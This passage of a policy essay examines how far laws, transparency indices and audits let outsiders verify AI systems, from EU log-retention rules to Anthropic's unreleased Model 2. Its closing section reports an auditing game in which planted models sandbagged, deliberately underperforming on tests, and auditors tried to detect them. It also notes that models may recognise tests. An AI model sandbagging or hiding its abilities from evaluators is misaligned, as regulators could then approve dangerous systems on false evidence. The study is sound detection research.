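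Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. Wilson and colleagues quote the British data regulator's view that "human input needs to be meaningful", and add that software suppliers and academic papers rarely make clear how to achieve this. To show that a review was meaningless, someone needs to know what the reviewer saw and did, but no general British law requires AI systems to log this.

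In a report of 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that Britain needs an AI Bill to protect human rights, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The government missed its deadline to reply and has made no commitments.

### Logs and technical documents

The European Commission's *Article 12*, the AI Act's logging rule, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks, monitor the system after release and supervise its daily operation.

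The rule sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. For a benefits system, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. It might log error messages and the time of each recommendation but not the claimant's data, the model version or the notes on the official's screen. Because the rule covers events in the system, it does not clearly require a record of what the human reviewer considered.

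Providers must also write technical documentation before they sell a high-risk system or put it into service. It covers the system's design, training data, test results, risk management and oversight measures, and the provider must keep it available to authorities for ten years. An auditor can therefore learn how a system was supposed to work long after they can no longer find out how it treated a particular person.

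The guaranteed retention period for logs is much shorter. The Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 19 requires providers to keep them for at least six months, and *Article 26* requires the same of deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's own control. If the supplier runs the software on its own servers, the welfare agency may have no logs to keep, and the auditor will have to ask the supplier for them.

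### A fault that surfaces after seven months

Suppose a new welfare system starts on 1 January 2028 and makes 10,000 recommendations a month. In one of every 1,000, it mistakes a hospital stay for a missed appointment, so ten people a month wrongly lose their payments. The agency deletes each log after six months. On 1 August, a hospital social worker notices the pattern and complains.

The agency still has its logs from 1 February onwards. These may reveal the fault if it persists, but they do not cover the ten people who lost payments in January. If nobody suspends the routine deletion until 1 November, the logs for January to April will be gone, including the entries for 40 of the people affected. If a software update fixed the fault at the end of January, even the logs that still existed in August would show nothing wrong.

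The agency could still find many of these people by comparing payment records with hospital admissions, and it could repay them without the logs. But it might not be able to tell what the system recommended in each case, what data it used, or whether an official had any chance to notice the mistake. The claimants would have trouble proving who was at fault.

The Act requires logs to be kept for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months. A regulator could argue that an agency should keep logs for at least as long as claimants have to appeal. The agency could answer that it met the six-month minimum, the only definite figure in the law, and that privacy rules discouraged it from keeping logs longer. No court has had to choose between these arguments, because the duty does not yet apply.

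### The duty to delete

The agency's privacy argument has some force. The GDPR forbids organisations to keep identifiable personal data for longer than they need it, and the welfare logs might mention illness or domestic violence. Claimants could suffer serious harm if the logs were stolen. Keeping the logs longer protects people who later discover a mistake, but it also prolongs the risk of theft for everyone else whose data is in them.

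The AI Act does not settle this conflict in favour of the auditor. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act, confirms that data-protection law continues to apply to personal data processed under the Act. Other EU or national law, "in particular" data-protection law, can override even the six-month minimum for keeping logs. Austria's communications regulator, RTR, reads the rule this way in *Deployer obligations*, which names the GDPR as one such law.

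The GDPR also has an exception that lets an organisation refuse to erase data it needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with a legal claim. This helps once a claimant has complained, but less when nobody has noticed the fault, because the agency has no particular claim in view when the deletion date arrives.

The conflict is sharper in tests for bias. To find out whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, a company may need to know people's ethnicity, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. The European Union already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data, and the Omnibus extended this permission to deployers and to the makers of other AI systems. The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Other parties may not receive or access the data.

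An outside auditor who wants to repeat the test will therefore probably find that the data no longer exists, and could not have obtained it from the company anyway. The company must record why it needed the data, but that record would not show whether it did the test properly. The company's claim to have removed the bias is fragile, in Seth and Sankarapu's terms, because nobody else can reproduce the check. The auditor could build a new test with other data, at some expense, but it might not match the original conditions.

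### What regulators can demand to see

Regulators can obtain far more information than the public or private auditors can, but their right to it depends on the kind of system and on what they have already tried.

| Body | What it can obtain under the AI Act | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| National market surveillance authority | Documentation and the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system | Access must be relevant and necessary for its work |
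| National market surveillance authority | Source code of a high-risk system | It needs the code to assess compliance, and checks based on data and documents have failed or run out |
| Notified body, an organisation approved to certify systems | The trained model and its relevant parameters | Only where it certifies the system, and after other reasonable means have failed |
| AI Office, part of the European Commission | A general-purpose model, through an interface or other technical means, including source code | Documents are insufficient to assess compliance, or it is investigating systemic risk |

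Article 74's condition on source code protects trade secrets and spares companies needless inspections, but it also slows access. A regulator investigating the welfare system would first have to work through the documents and data and then explain why they were not enough. Even then, the source code may not reveal much, because the code that runs a neural network can be short and ordinary, and the behaviour that matters comes from the weights.

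The Act explicitly mentions trained parameters in its rules for notified bodies, but most high-risk uses in public life, including welfare, do not need a notified body's approval. The provider assesses its own system instead, so the strongest right to white-box access does not help with the welfare system.

Since August 2026, Article 92 of the EU AI Act has let the AI Office evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can also fine a company that refuses access. This could give outsiders more access than the voluntary arrangements they have mostly relied on. But the article leaves the depth of access to each request, and a request for an interface alone would give evaluators only black-box access.

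### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The EU did not reword the rules on logging, human oversight, log retention, source code or the evaluation of general-purpose models. It said it postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

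The delay can extend past the new dates. A high-risk system already in use when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A welfare system introduced in 2026 could therefore run for about four years before the Act required it to keep logs.

Several smaller amendments reduce the information that companies have to produce or publish:

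- Small mid-cap companies, which are somewhat larger than small and medium-sized ones, can now use a simplified form for technical documentation, as smaller companies already could.
- A provider who decides that its system is exempt from the high-risk rules no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons in the EU database. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment.
- Employers must support the development of their staff's knowledge of AI, but do not have to guarantee any particular level.
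- The Commission can relax specific duties for AI in some products, including the duties on logs and human oversight, if other EU rules protect people equally well.

Other amendments let checkers learn more. A company that turns an AI system into a high-risk one can demand documentation, technical access and a list of known failures from the original provider, unless that provider has ruled out high-risk use. The AI Office can inspect premises, copy and seal records, and order companies to explain their systems and preserve data. A company that obstructs the office may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

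These powers cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for most other systems, so the AI Office would not normally oversee a welfare system that one firm built on another firm's model.

An order to preserve data also works only if the data still exists. The AI Office has five years from an infringement to act against a company, or longer if the infringement continues, but the company may have deleted the relevant logs after six months. For up to four and a half years, the AI Office could therefore have the power to punish a violation but no logs to prove it. Other evidence, such as emails or technical documents, might still be enough.

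### California's narrower law

California considered a law with more direct checks and then passed one that relies mainly on disclosure. The earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most powerful models to hire outside auditors every year and to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish reports on their models. The largest companies must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

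Seth and Sankarapu describe this as keeping the claims about catastrophic risk while removing the means of verifying them. The duties to hire an auditor and to build in a shutdown capability did disappear. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors, but not to give them any particular access. Seth and Sankarapu are wrong to list civil penalties among the losses, because the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large frontier developer.

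SB 1047 called for methods that independent checkers were not using, as Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge, so the veto did not remove a working system of verification. Had the bill become law, its auditors might have had to certify things they could not verify. But they would have had a legal reason to ask for more access, and companies would have had to answer them.

SB 53 is better at preserving what companies withhold. A developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages from its published documents, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted versions for five years. A court or investigator could later recover those versions, but not a welfare log that the agency deleted after six months.

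### The White House Accord

Voluntary external auditing has since returned to American policy. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes the accord in *What's In A Name?* as a set of voluntary commitments and explains that the administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence".

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before those standards exist.

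It is easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor by a deadline. The value of the audit depends on what the contract says about which systems and staff the auditor can reach, whether the company can edit the findings, and what happens if the two disagree. If the company refuses to provide evidence and no law backs the auditor, the auditor can complain or resign but cannot force the company to produce it.

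### Weapons rules and foreign inspectors

The AI Act does not cover systems whose only purpose is military, defence or national security, according to Osborne Clarke's text. After 13 years of discussion, governments agreed on 21 November 2026, at a UN arms conference in Geneva, to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat (2026) in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding. The United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

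Checking compliance would be difficult even with a binding treaty. A treaty might require an officer to approve every target, for example, but a drone that waits for approval and one that does not may be the same aircraft with different software settings. Inspectors could not then tell them apart from satellite images or by examining the hardware. They could examine the software, but the military could change it after they left.

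Seth and Sankarapu cite a proposal by Baker and colleagues for verifying international AI agreements through secure hardware, site inspections, records of computing power, personnel mechanisms and information sharing. These methods mainly cover the infrastructure used to produce models. They could help show that a state had trained a large model, but not whether an officer in the field considered a target before approving it.

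The weapon's own records would be more promising evidence. Each side could log who approved an attack, when, and what information that person had, then open the log to investigators after a disputed strike. The AI Act already requires similar but less complete logs for biometric identification. But a foreign state would need proof that the log was genuine and included every attack, and the military that kept it would worry about revealing its tactics.

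Compliance would be easier to inspect if rules covered physical features, such as a weapon's range or how long it can operate. Such rules would limit the harm a weapon can do, but they would not show who controls it. Governments may also accept rules they cannot verify. For example, states joined the Biological Weapons Convention even though it has no inspection system.

### How 21 laws and policies score

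For each of the 21 instruments in their inventory, Seth and Sankarapu recorded what it explicitly requires, what must be true of a model for that requirement to make sense, what evidence the instrument accepts, and how much access that evidence needs. They then compared the access needed with the access that independent checkers routinely have. A green rating means that outsiders can already check the claims, amber means that they could partly do so with deeper access under secure conditions, and red means that the necessary access is not in general use.

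| Score | Number | Instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Green and amber | 1 | Singapore's AI Verify and its framework for generative AI |
| Amber | 16 | Most of the rest, including the EU's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models, South Korea's AI Basic Act and China's rules on generative AI |
| Red | 3 | The EU's high-risk rules, SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047 |
| No score | 1 | A UN General Assembly resolution |

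The accompanying text refers to four red instruments, but it appears to count SB 1047 twice.

A good score does not mean that a law protects people well, because a government could improve its score by asking companies to prove less. Singapore scored best because AI Verify mostly tests properties that outsiders can measure by using a system, and does little to test for hidden objectives or deception. SB 1047 scored red because it required white-box access, which independent checkers did not routinely have.

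The red score for SB 53 depends heavily on how the statute is read. Seth and Sankarapu say that its evidence presupposes black-box tests and documents. They list the same access for the EU's general-purpose rules and for South Korea's law, which both scored amber. They justify the red score by reading into SB 53 a claim that a model has no hidden objectives. The statute requires companies to assess and disclose catastrophic risks, including loss of control, but does not require them to prove that a model has no such objectives. On a narrower reading, SB 53 could easily be amber.

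Other parts of the coding are also uncertain. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal texts and used secondary sources for the rest. The United Arab Emirates' AI strategy has an amber score but no recorded access level. The inventory ends in early 2026, so it does not reflect the Omnibus or the White House Accord.

Seth and Sankarapu found that no instrument is limited to claims that outsiders can fully check, and this main result held when they changed the scores of five disputed instruments. The result is fairly easy to reach, because a single unverifiable claim is enough for a law to fail. The inventory supports the general finding that laws require more proof than outsiders can obtain, but it is much weaker evidence for ranking the laws against each other.

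## Measurements of how much AI developers disclose

Seth and Sankarapu believe that the audit gap is widening, but they had no data on the trend. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few measures repeated over several years. Researchers at Stanford and other universities started it in 2023 to score companies on what they publish about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in the latest edition, published in December 2025.

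Much of the sharp rise and later fall in these averages came from changes in which companies the researchers scored, what they asked and how they gathered the answers, rather than from changes in how open companies were.

### How the index works

The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data, labour and computing power. One of these is whether the company discloses its five largest sources of licensed training data. Another 30 cover the model itself, including tests of its abilities and risks, and 36 cover how the model is used and how the company monitors that use.

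For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 23 companies to report on every indicator, and seven did. The researchers wrote the reports for six more companies, using public documents and an AI agent that searched for anything they had missed. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreed 89% of the time, and settled their differences by discussion. Companies could then contest the results or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

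A score therefore depends partly on how much effort a company puts into the exercise and partly on what searchers can find. On average, the AI agent found more than the human team on 13 indicators per company, and the human team found more on eight, so even specialists miss some of what companies publish. A company earns a point for making a specific enough statement, whether or not anyone has checked that it is true.

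### How much of the fall is real

The average score fell 17 points between 2024 and 2025. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral, a French developer, from 55 to 18. IBM rose from 64 to 95, the highest score in the index's history.

Comparing the same companies over time gives a much smaller fall:

| Companies compared | Earlier average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those scored in each year (14 in 2024, 13 in 2025) | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
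| The nine scored in both 2024 and 2025 | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven of those nine that wrote their own reports in both years | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |
| The six scored in every edition, from 2023 to 2025 | 35.8 | 43.0 | +7.2 |

Most of the 17-point fall comes from changes in which companies the index covers. The five that left after 2024 had averaged about 63 points, while the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

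The comparison of nine companies still mixes two ways of gathering information. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024, but the researchers wrote them in 2025. A company that writes its own report can disclose information that no outsider could have found, so its score will usually fall if it stops writing one. Five of the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years scored lower in 2025, but large gains by IBM and Writer, which makes AI for businesses, offset most of those losses, so the average for the seven fell by less than two points.

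These narrower comparisons may understate the decline because they leave out companies that stopped reporting, which is itself a way of withholding information. Microsoft wrote a report in 2024 but refused in 2025, so it has no second score and its refusal does not lower the average. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to report fell from 74% to 30%.

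The researchers also rewrote most of the test. Of the 100 indicators, nine stayed the same, 36 changed and 55 were new. Some became harder to meet. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities vaguely, but now has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for. Others became easier, such as one that now requires companies to name only their five largest data sources instead of all of them. The totals don't show how the same companies would have scored on the old test, so a change of two or six points is too small to establish a general trend.

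Better evidence of decline comes from facts that companies used to publish and no longer do. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing the size of its training data and the energy used in training. Meta still named the type of chip it used but no longer said how many, and it published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out. Mistral released the weights of its 2024 flagship model but not those of its 2025 flagship. Outside checkers lost the most from Mistral's change, because anyone could examine the earlier model's internals without permission.

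The rise from 37 to 58 in 2024 needs similar caution. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) instead asked companies for reports, in which the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The public gained from this, but the companies released the information because the researchers asked for it, and some of the gain disappeared when fewer companies agreed to answer in 2025.

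The six companies in all three editions of the index gained seven points on average between 2023 and 2025. That gain came entirely from AI21 Labs and Amazon, and the average score of the other four fell. Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores of the six in 2023 and the lowest in 2025. These results suggest that some of the most influential developers have become more secretive, but not that disclosure has collapsed across the industry.

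### What companies leave out

For someone checking AI companies, the gaps in disclosure matter more than the average scores. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed least about properties of training data, where they earned 15% of the available points, followed by data on how people use the models (25%), computing power (26%) and the models' impact (29%). Companies did best on measures to reduce risks in use (75%) and on acceptable-use policies and release practices (both 69%), so it is much easier to find out what a company forbids than how often people break its rules.

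Test results follow a similar pattern. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on their models' abilities, but only two released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. Four published risk evaluations when they released their models, but only IBM's were reproducible. Three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked, but outsiders could not reproduce any of it. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a high score might partly reflect memorised answers. Most of these claims are fragile by Seth and Sankarapu's definition.

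Companies have reasons not to disclose information. Many are fighting copyright lawsuits over training data, and details of their computing power could help competitors. Google also argues that publishing its data sources would make it easier for attackers to plant harmful material in them. These arguments are plausible for some indicators, but Anthropic gave the same general reason for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary.

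IBM earned every point for disclosing what went into its model, so at least one large company can disclose that much. But IBM put the cost of an 8-billion-parameter model in its Granite series at $10 million, and it sells mainly to businesses that want to know what they are buying. A company spending far more to compete at the frontier has more to lose from disclosure. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclosed the least about the models that probably used the most computing power.

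A high score can also hide missing information. Under the 2025 rules, a company often gets a point for saying it lacks some information and naming the party that has it. IBM and Writer, which have the best scores on usage data, both say they don't know important facts about how their customers use their models. These admissions are useful, but an auditor would still have to get the facts from the customers.

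Releasing a model's weights does not disclose its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released a model's weights, data and training code together, so the omission is not technically necessary. In December 2026, a few months after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both spoken in favour of transparency, Ritchie's *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (2026) was still urging developers to publish the computing power used to train each model.

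### What outsiders can see of AI agents

The index covers models, but agents raise further questions because they can change things without anyone approving each step. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examines 63 public documents about AI agents. Of these, 46 are research papers and the rest are mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Shi and DiFranzo judged whether a reader could learn from each document what the agent can do and how people can control it.

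| What a reader would look for | Clearly described | Partly described | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Traces of what the agent did | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Checkpoints before consequential actions | 6 | 40 | 17 |
| Checks independent of the agent | 4 | 36 | 23 |
| Ways to undo or repair an action | 2 | 38 | 23 |
| Ways for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

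Most documents fall in the middle column because they mention human review or error handling but leave out the details. A document might mention human approval without specifying whether it comes before or after a payment. Shi and DiFranzo counted a checkpoint as clearly described only if it came before a consequential action, and they did not count a second call to the same model as an independent check. They also did not count retrying a failed task as recovery, because a retry might not repair anything. For example, if an agent has sent a message to the wrong person, sending it again makes the problem worse.

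The documents mostly serve developers, who need traces to find bugs. People affected by an agent's actions need different information. An airline's agent might log every call it made to the booking system, while a passenger whose flight it cancelled has no way to see the log or demand a correction. The only clear description of how to challenge a decision came from general design research and did not concern a particular agent.

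Most of the sample is research papers, and an appeals process is largely irrelevant to a paper about how well an agent writes code. This does not explain the whole difference, because among the 17 other documents, 11 clearly described tools and nine described traces, but only one described checkpoints and none described recovery. The exact counts deserve little weight, however, because a single coder did the main classification and the sample was chosen by hand.

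Shi and DiFranzo also measured only what documents describe. An agent may have controls that its makers never mention, and outsiders may not be allowed to read an agent's traces even when the documents describe them clearly. Nobody has repeated the audit, so it can't show whether agents are becoming more or less open.

### Researchers' access to platforms and usage data

Researchers can learn a lot about an automated system without the company's cooperation if they can collect data on what the system does. This has become harder on social media. In 2023, Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data interface for researchers, and Reddit began charging heavy users of its interface. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a free tool that journalists and academics used to track how posts spread, and directed approved researchers to a replacement with stricter conditions for access.

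European law has moved in the opposite direction. Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, officially vetted researchers studying systemic risks in the EU can request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. The article also covers researchers' access to data that is already public on a platform. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

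Vetted researchers may now see information that the old interfaces never offered, such as internal data on how a recommendation algorithm behaves. But they need an affiliation with a research organisation, secure storage and a regulator's approval, so someone who notices a problem can no longer download the data and investigate immediately. Platforms can also ask the regulator to change a request if they do not have the data or if supplying it would endanger trade secrets.

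The right to data under Article 40 covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates the service as a very large platform or search engine. Otherwise, researchers depend on what developers offer. Wan and colleagues found that five of 13 companies disclosed a programme of free credits for outside researchers, and that only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they gave anyone specialised access and to how many people. No company published detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model. Anthropic came closest by publishing an analysis of a million conversations, but it chose the categories and did not release the conversations.

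### Models that never leave the company

Credits and interfaces are useless for a model that only its developer can run. Anthropic disclosed such a model, called "Model 2", in August 2026. The company uses it heavily for coding and work by AI agents and has no plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory models it does not intend to release.

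The public has no access to Model 2, even as a black box. Most of what outsiders know about its abilities comes from figures Anthropic published. *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on 449 problems from Anthropic's own research and engineering, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had announced by then. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%. Because the problems come from inside the company, outsiders cannot repeat the test or judge whether 85% is the right threshold.

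An internal model can affect people who never use it. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 to produce code and data, and a subtle fault in either could reach a product before anyone outside the company had heard of the model. The Transparency Index would not detect this, because the researchers score one flagship model per company, and every flagship in the 2025 edition was already on the market. A company could therefore keep its score while doing more of its important work with systems that outsiders know nothing about.

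It is harder to say how far other developers' internal models are ahead of their public ones. If a company doesn't mention a more advanced internal model, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has one. California's SB 53 reduces this uncertainty for the state government by requiring the largest frontier developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The public does not automatically see these summaries.

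### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic revealed the existence of Model 2 voluntarily, which is also evidence against the idea that developers are simply disclosing less. It did so in its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document of a kind it publishes every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The report gives the company's argument, claim by claim, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misaligned behaviour. It also describes how Anthropic monitors its models internally and lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

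A document's length is weak evidence of openness because, as Ananny and Crawford warned, a company can bury what matters under a mass of material. Disclosures that a company would prefer not to make are more informative. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also admitted that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons had not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious thing in the document. The internal setting that disabled the filters had also disabled logging, so routine monitoring missed the problem for almost a year. Anthropic later found no evidence of misuse.

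The blogger thezvi (2026) had doubted the value of these reports, but changed position in *Anthropic Risk Report* because this one contained so much that Anthropic did not have to disclose. That judgement assumes that the company is not leaving out the worst. 吕 argues that Anthropic was using talk of danger to advertise its models' power shortly before selling shares to the public. This could explain why the company wrote about Model 2, but it explains less well why it disclosed the broken filters, which make Anthropic look careless without making its technology look good.

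An embarrassing admission is stronger evidence than a reassurance, because a company that cared only about its image would be unlikely to admit the failure. But the admission is strong evidence only about that failure. Readers still can't work out how many others the company missed or left out.

The report also describes a loss of information inside the company. According to 吕, Anthropic says that its most concrete task-based tests have become too easy to measure further improvements, and that it is finding its own models harder to understand. More openness would not solve this problem. If all of a developer's recent models get nearly full marks on a test, publishing every result would still not show readers which model was the most capable.

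Other disclosures have grown too. Developers publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, test results and safeguards, and Free Systems' *Model Cards* compares their contents across generations. Some reports come from outside the developers, as when the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in August 2026 that Mythos 5 had taken potentially harmful actions against real people and organisations during a test with its safeguards removed. New laws in the EU and California now require some disclosures, including a public summary of training data under the AI Act. Wan and colleagues expected this duty to raise scores in 2026, but no later edition has tested the prediction.

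### Public documents and privileged access

Companies share some of the information they withhold from the public with a few outsiders. Anthropic redacts its risk reports, and the table of contents of one earlier report lists an appendix only as "Appendix redacted". Anthropic says it redacts text that would make misuse easier, or that is commercially sensitive and would not benefit the public enough to justify publishing it. It also says that some external reviewers will see the removed text and comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

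This practice began with Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), when METR received all the redacted text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) records that, for a later review, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and a separate confidential document that included results from Anthropic's internal monitoring.

Public disclosure can shrink while privileged access grows. Meta and OpenAI gave the public less information in 2025 than in 2024, while METR and other evaluators expanded their work with developers. Social media research has changed in a similar way. Free tools have closed, and official vetting now gives fewer researchers access to more detailed data.

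A reviewer with privileged access can catch errors that no member of the public could find, and publishing everything would sometimes help attackers. But the public sees the reviewer's conclusion and not the evidence. People who distrust the developer must then decide whether to trust the reviewer, who may have only as much access as the developer chose to give. Publishing weights or data also lets thousands of people look for faults that the developer and its chosen reviewer never considered.

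Neither kind of disclosure would settle most cases like the welfare claimant's appeal. The auditor might learn from a system card that the underlying model makes certain mistakes, and from METR's work that the developer's account of its risks is reasonable. But the appeal depends on the agency's own records, and the Transparency Index covers only companies that develop AI, not organisations that use it, such as the agency.

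## Experiments on what auditors and reviewers can detect

Researchers can test whether a kind of access to a model helps auditors find faults by planting a fault in the model, giving auditors that access and counting how often they find the fault. The researchers know the right answer in advance, which nobody does in an audit of a commercial model. They can test human reviewers the same way, by mixing known errors into the work the reviewers check.

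### The dispute over black-box audits

In early 2024, outside audits of the most advanced models relied mainly on black-box access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that auditors needed more access. Auditors can't try every possible input, so they find only the faults that their own questions trigger. They also can't tell whether a harmless answer comes from the model or from a filter the developer added. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

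White-box access would let auditors calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of trying inputs one at a time. They could also train the model further to see whether it has abilities it does not normally display. Training data and internal documents would help them trace a fault to its cause.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, mainly because its results can clearly be attributed to the system. If two invented claimants differ only in nationality and get different recommendations, the supplier cannot reply that the auditor misread the code. The test also still works after the supplier replaces the model, exposes no trade secrets, and is cheap enough to repeat often.

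Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. To decide how much further access an auditor needs, they suggest treating the audit as a statistical test of a legal presumption. A law might presume that a system does not discriminate and specify how strong the evidence must be to overturn it. The auditor can then work out what data the test requires. The choice of presumption matters a lot when evidence is poor, because an inconclusive audit leaves the presumption in place.

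### The UK auditing game

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how much extra access to a model helps auditors detect sandbagging, in which the model performs worse on a test than it could. A regulator who relied on such a test might allow a dangerous model into use. The UK AI Security Institute ran the study with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic.

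One team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning that they underperformed on some tests. A second team of the same size, the auditors, had to identify them. They could compare each model with a small model that they knew to be sound. To win, they had to put the probability of sandbagging at at least 90% for each faulty model and at most 50% for each sound one, and support every accusation with evidence that a referee could follow.

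In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine internal activity. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could now also train the models. They classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second.

| Model | What it was | Auditors' estimate after phase one | Auditors' estimate after phase two |
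|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Sound | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Maple | Sound | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one kind of test | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Yew | Sound | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

After the first phase, the auditors wrote that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Its mistakes read like those of an honest but weaker model, so its answers didn't reveal that it was underperforming on purpose. Two of the sound models looked worse because of harmless quirks. Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Baobab overused double negatives. An AI agent that helped read the answers also found Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test suspicious, reasoning that a model trying to look average would aim for about half.

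Yew was the model the auditors were using as their example of a sound one, but the other team had padded it to look larger. The auditors expected a larger model to do better, so they thought its ordinary mistakes were deliberate.

Training the models helped the auditors more than anything else they tried. They trained a model on one correct worked answer and measured how much its score rose, expecting a model that was holding back to improve more than one already doing its best. Cedar improved sharply on many tests, and the auditors changed their minds about it. But Baobab also gained 10 points on the science test, so they continued to suspect it. They ran out of time to train Yew at all, or to train Oak on the kind of task where it was sandbagging. When Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on that kind of task after the game, its score rose by about 35 points, which would probably have exposed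 it.

The technique is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single example restored the full performance of both faulty models, so an evaluator could train every model this way and measure the result without deciding which ones had held back. A regulator could then learn the most a model can do, but not whether it conceals its abilities.

Taylor and colleagues point out that the game does not give a detection rate. It involved one team of auditors and ten models, including five easier ones from a practice round. In the main game, the auditors' false-alarm and miss rates added up to 1.5 in the first phase and about 1.2 in the second, which is worse than the average of 1 expected from guessing. But with only five models, this could be bad luck. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19% of the time.

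At the end of each phase, the auditors were also right about one of the two sandbagging models, but one success in two attempts is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. They did better in the practice round, when the other team made little effort to fool them. In that round, they caught one of two faulty models, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused no sound model.

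### Evidence that auditors had and did not use

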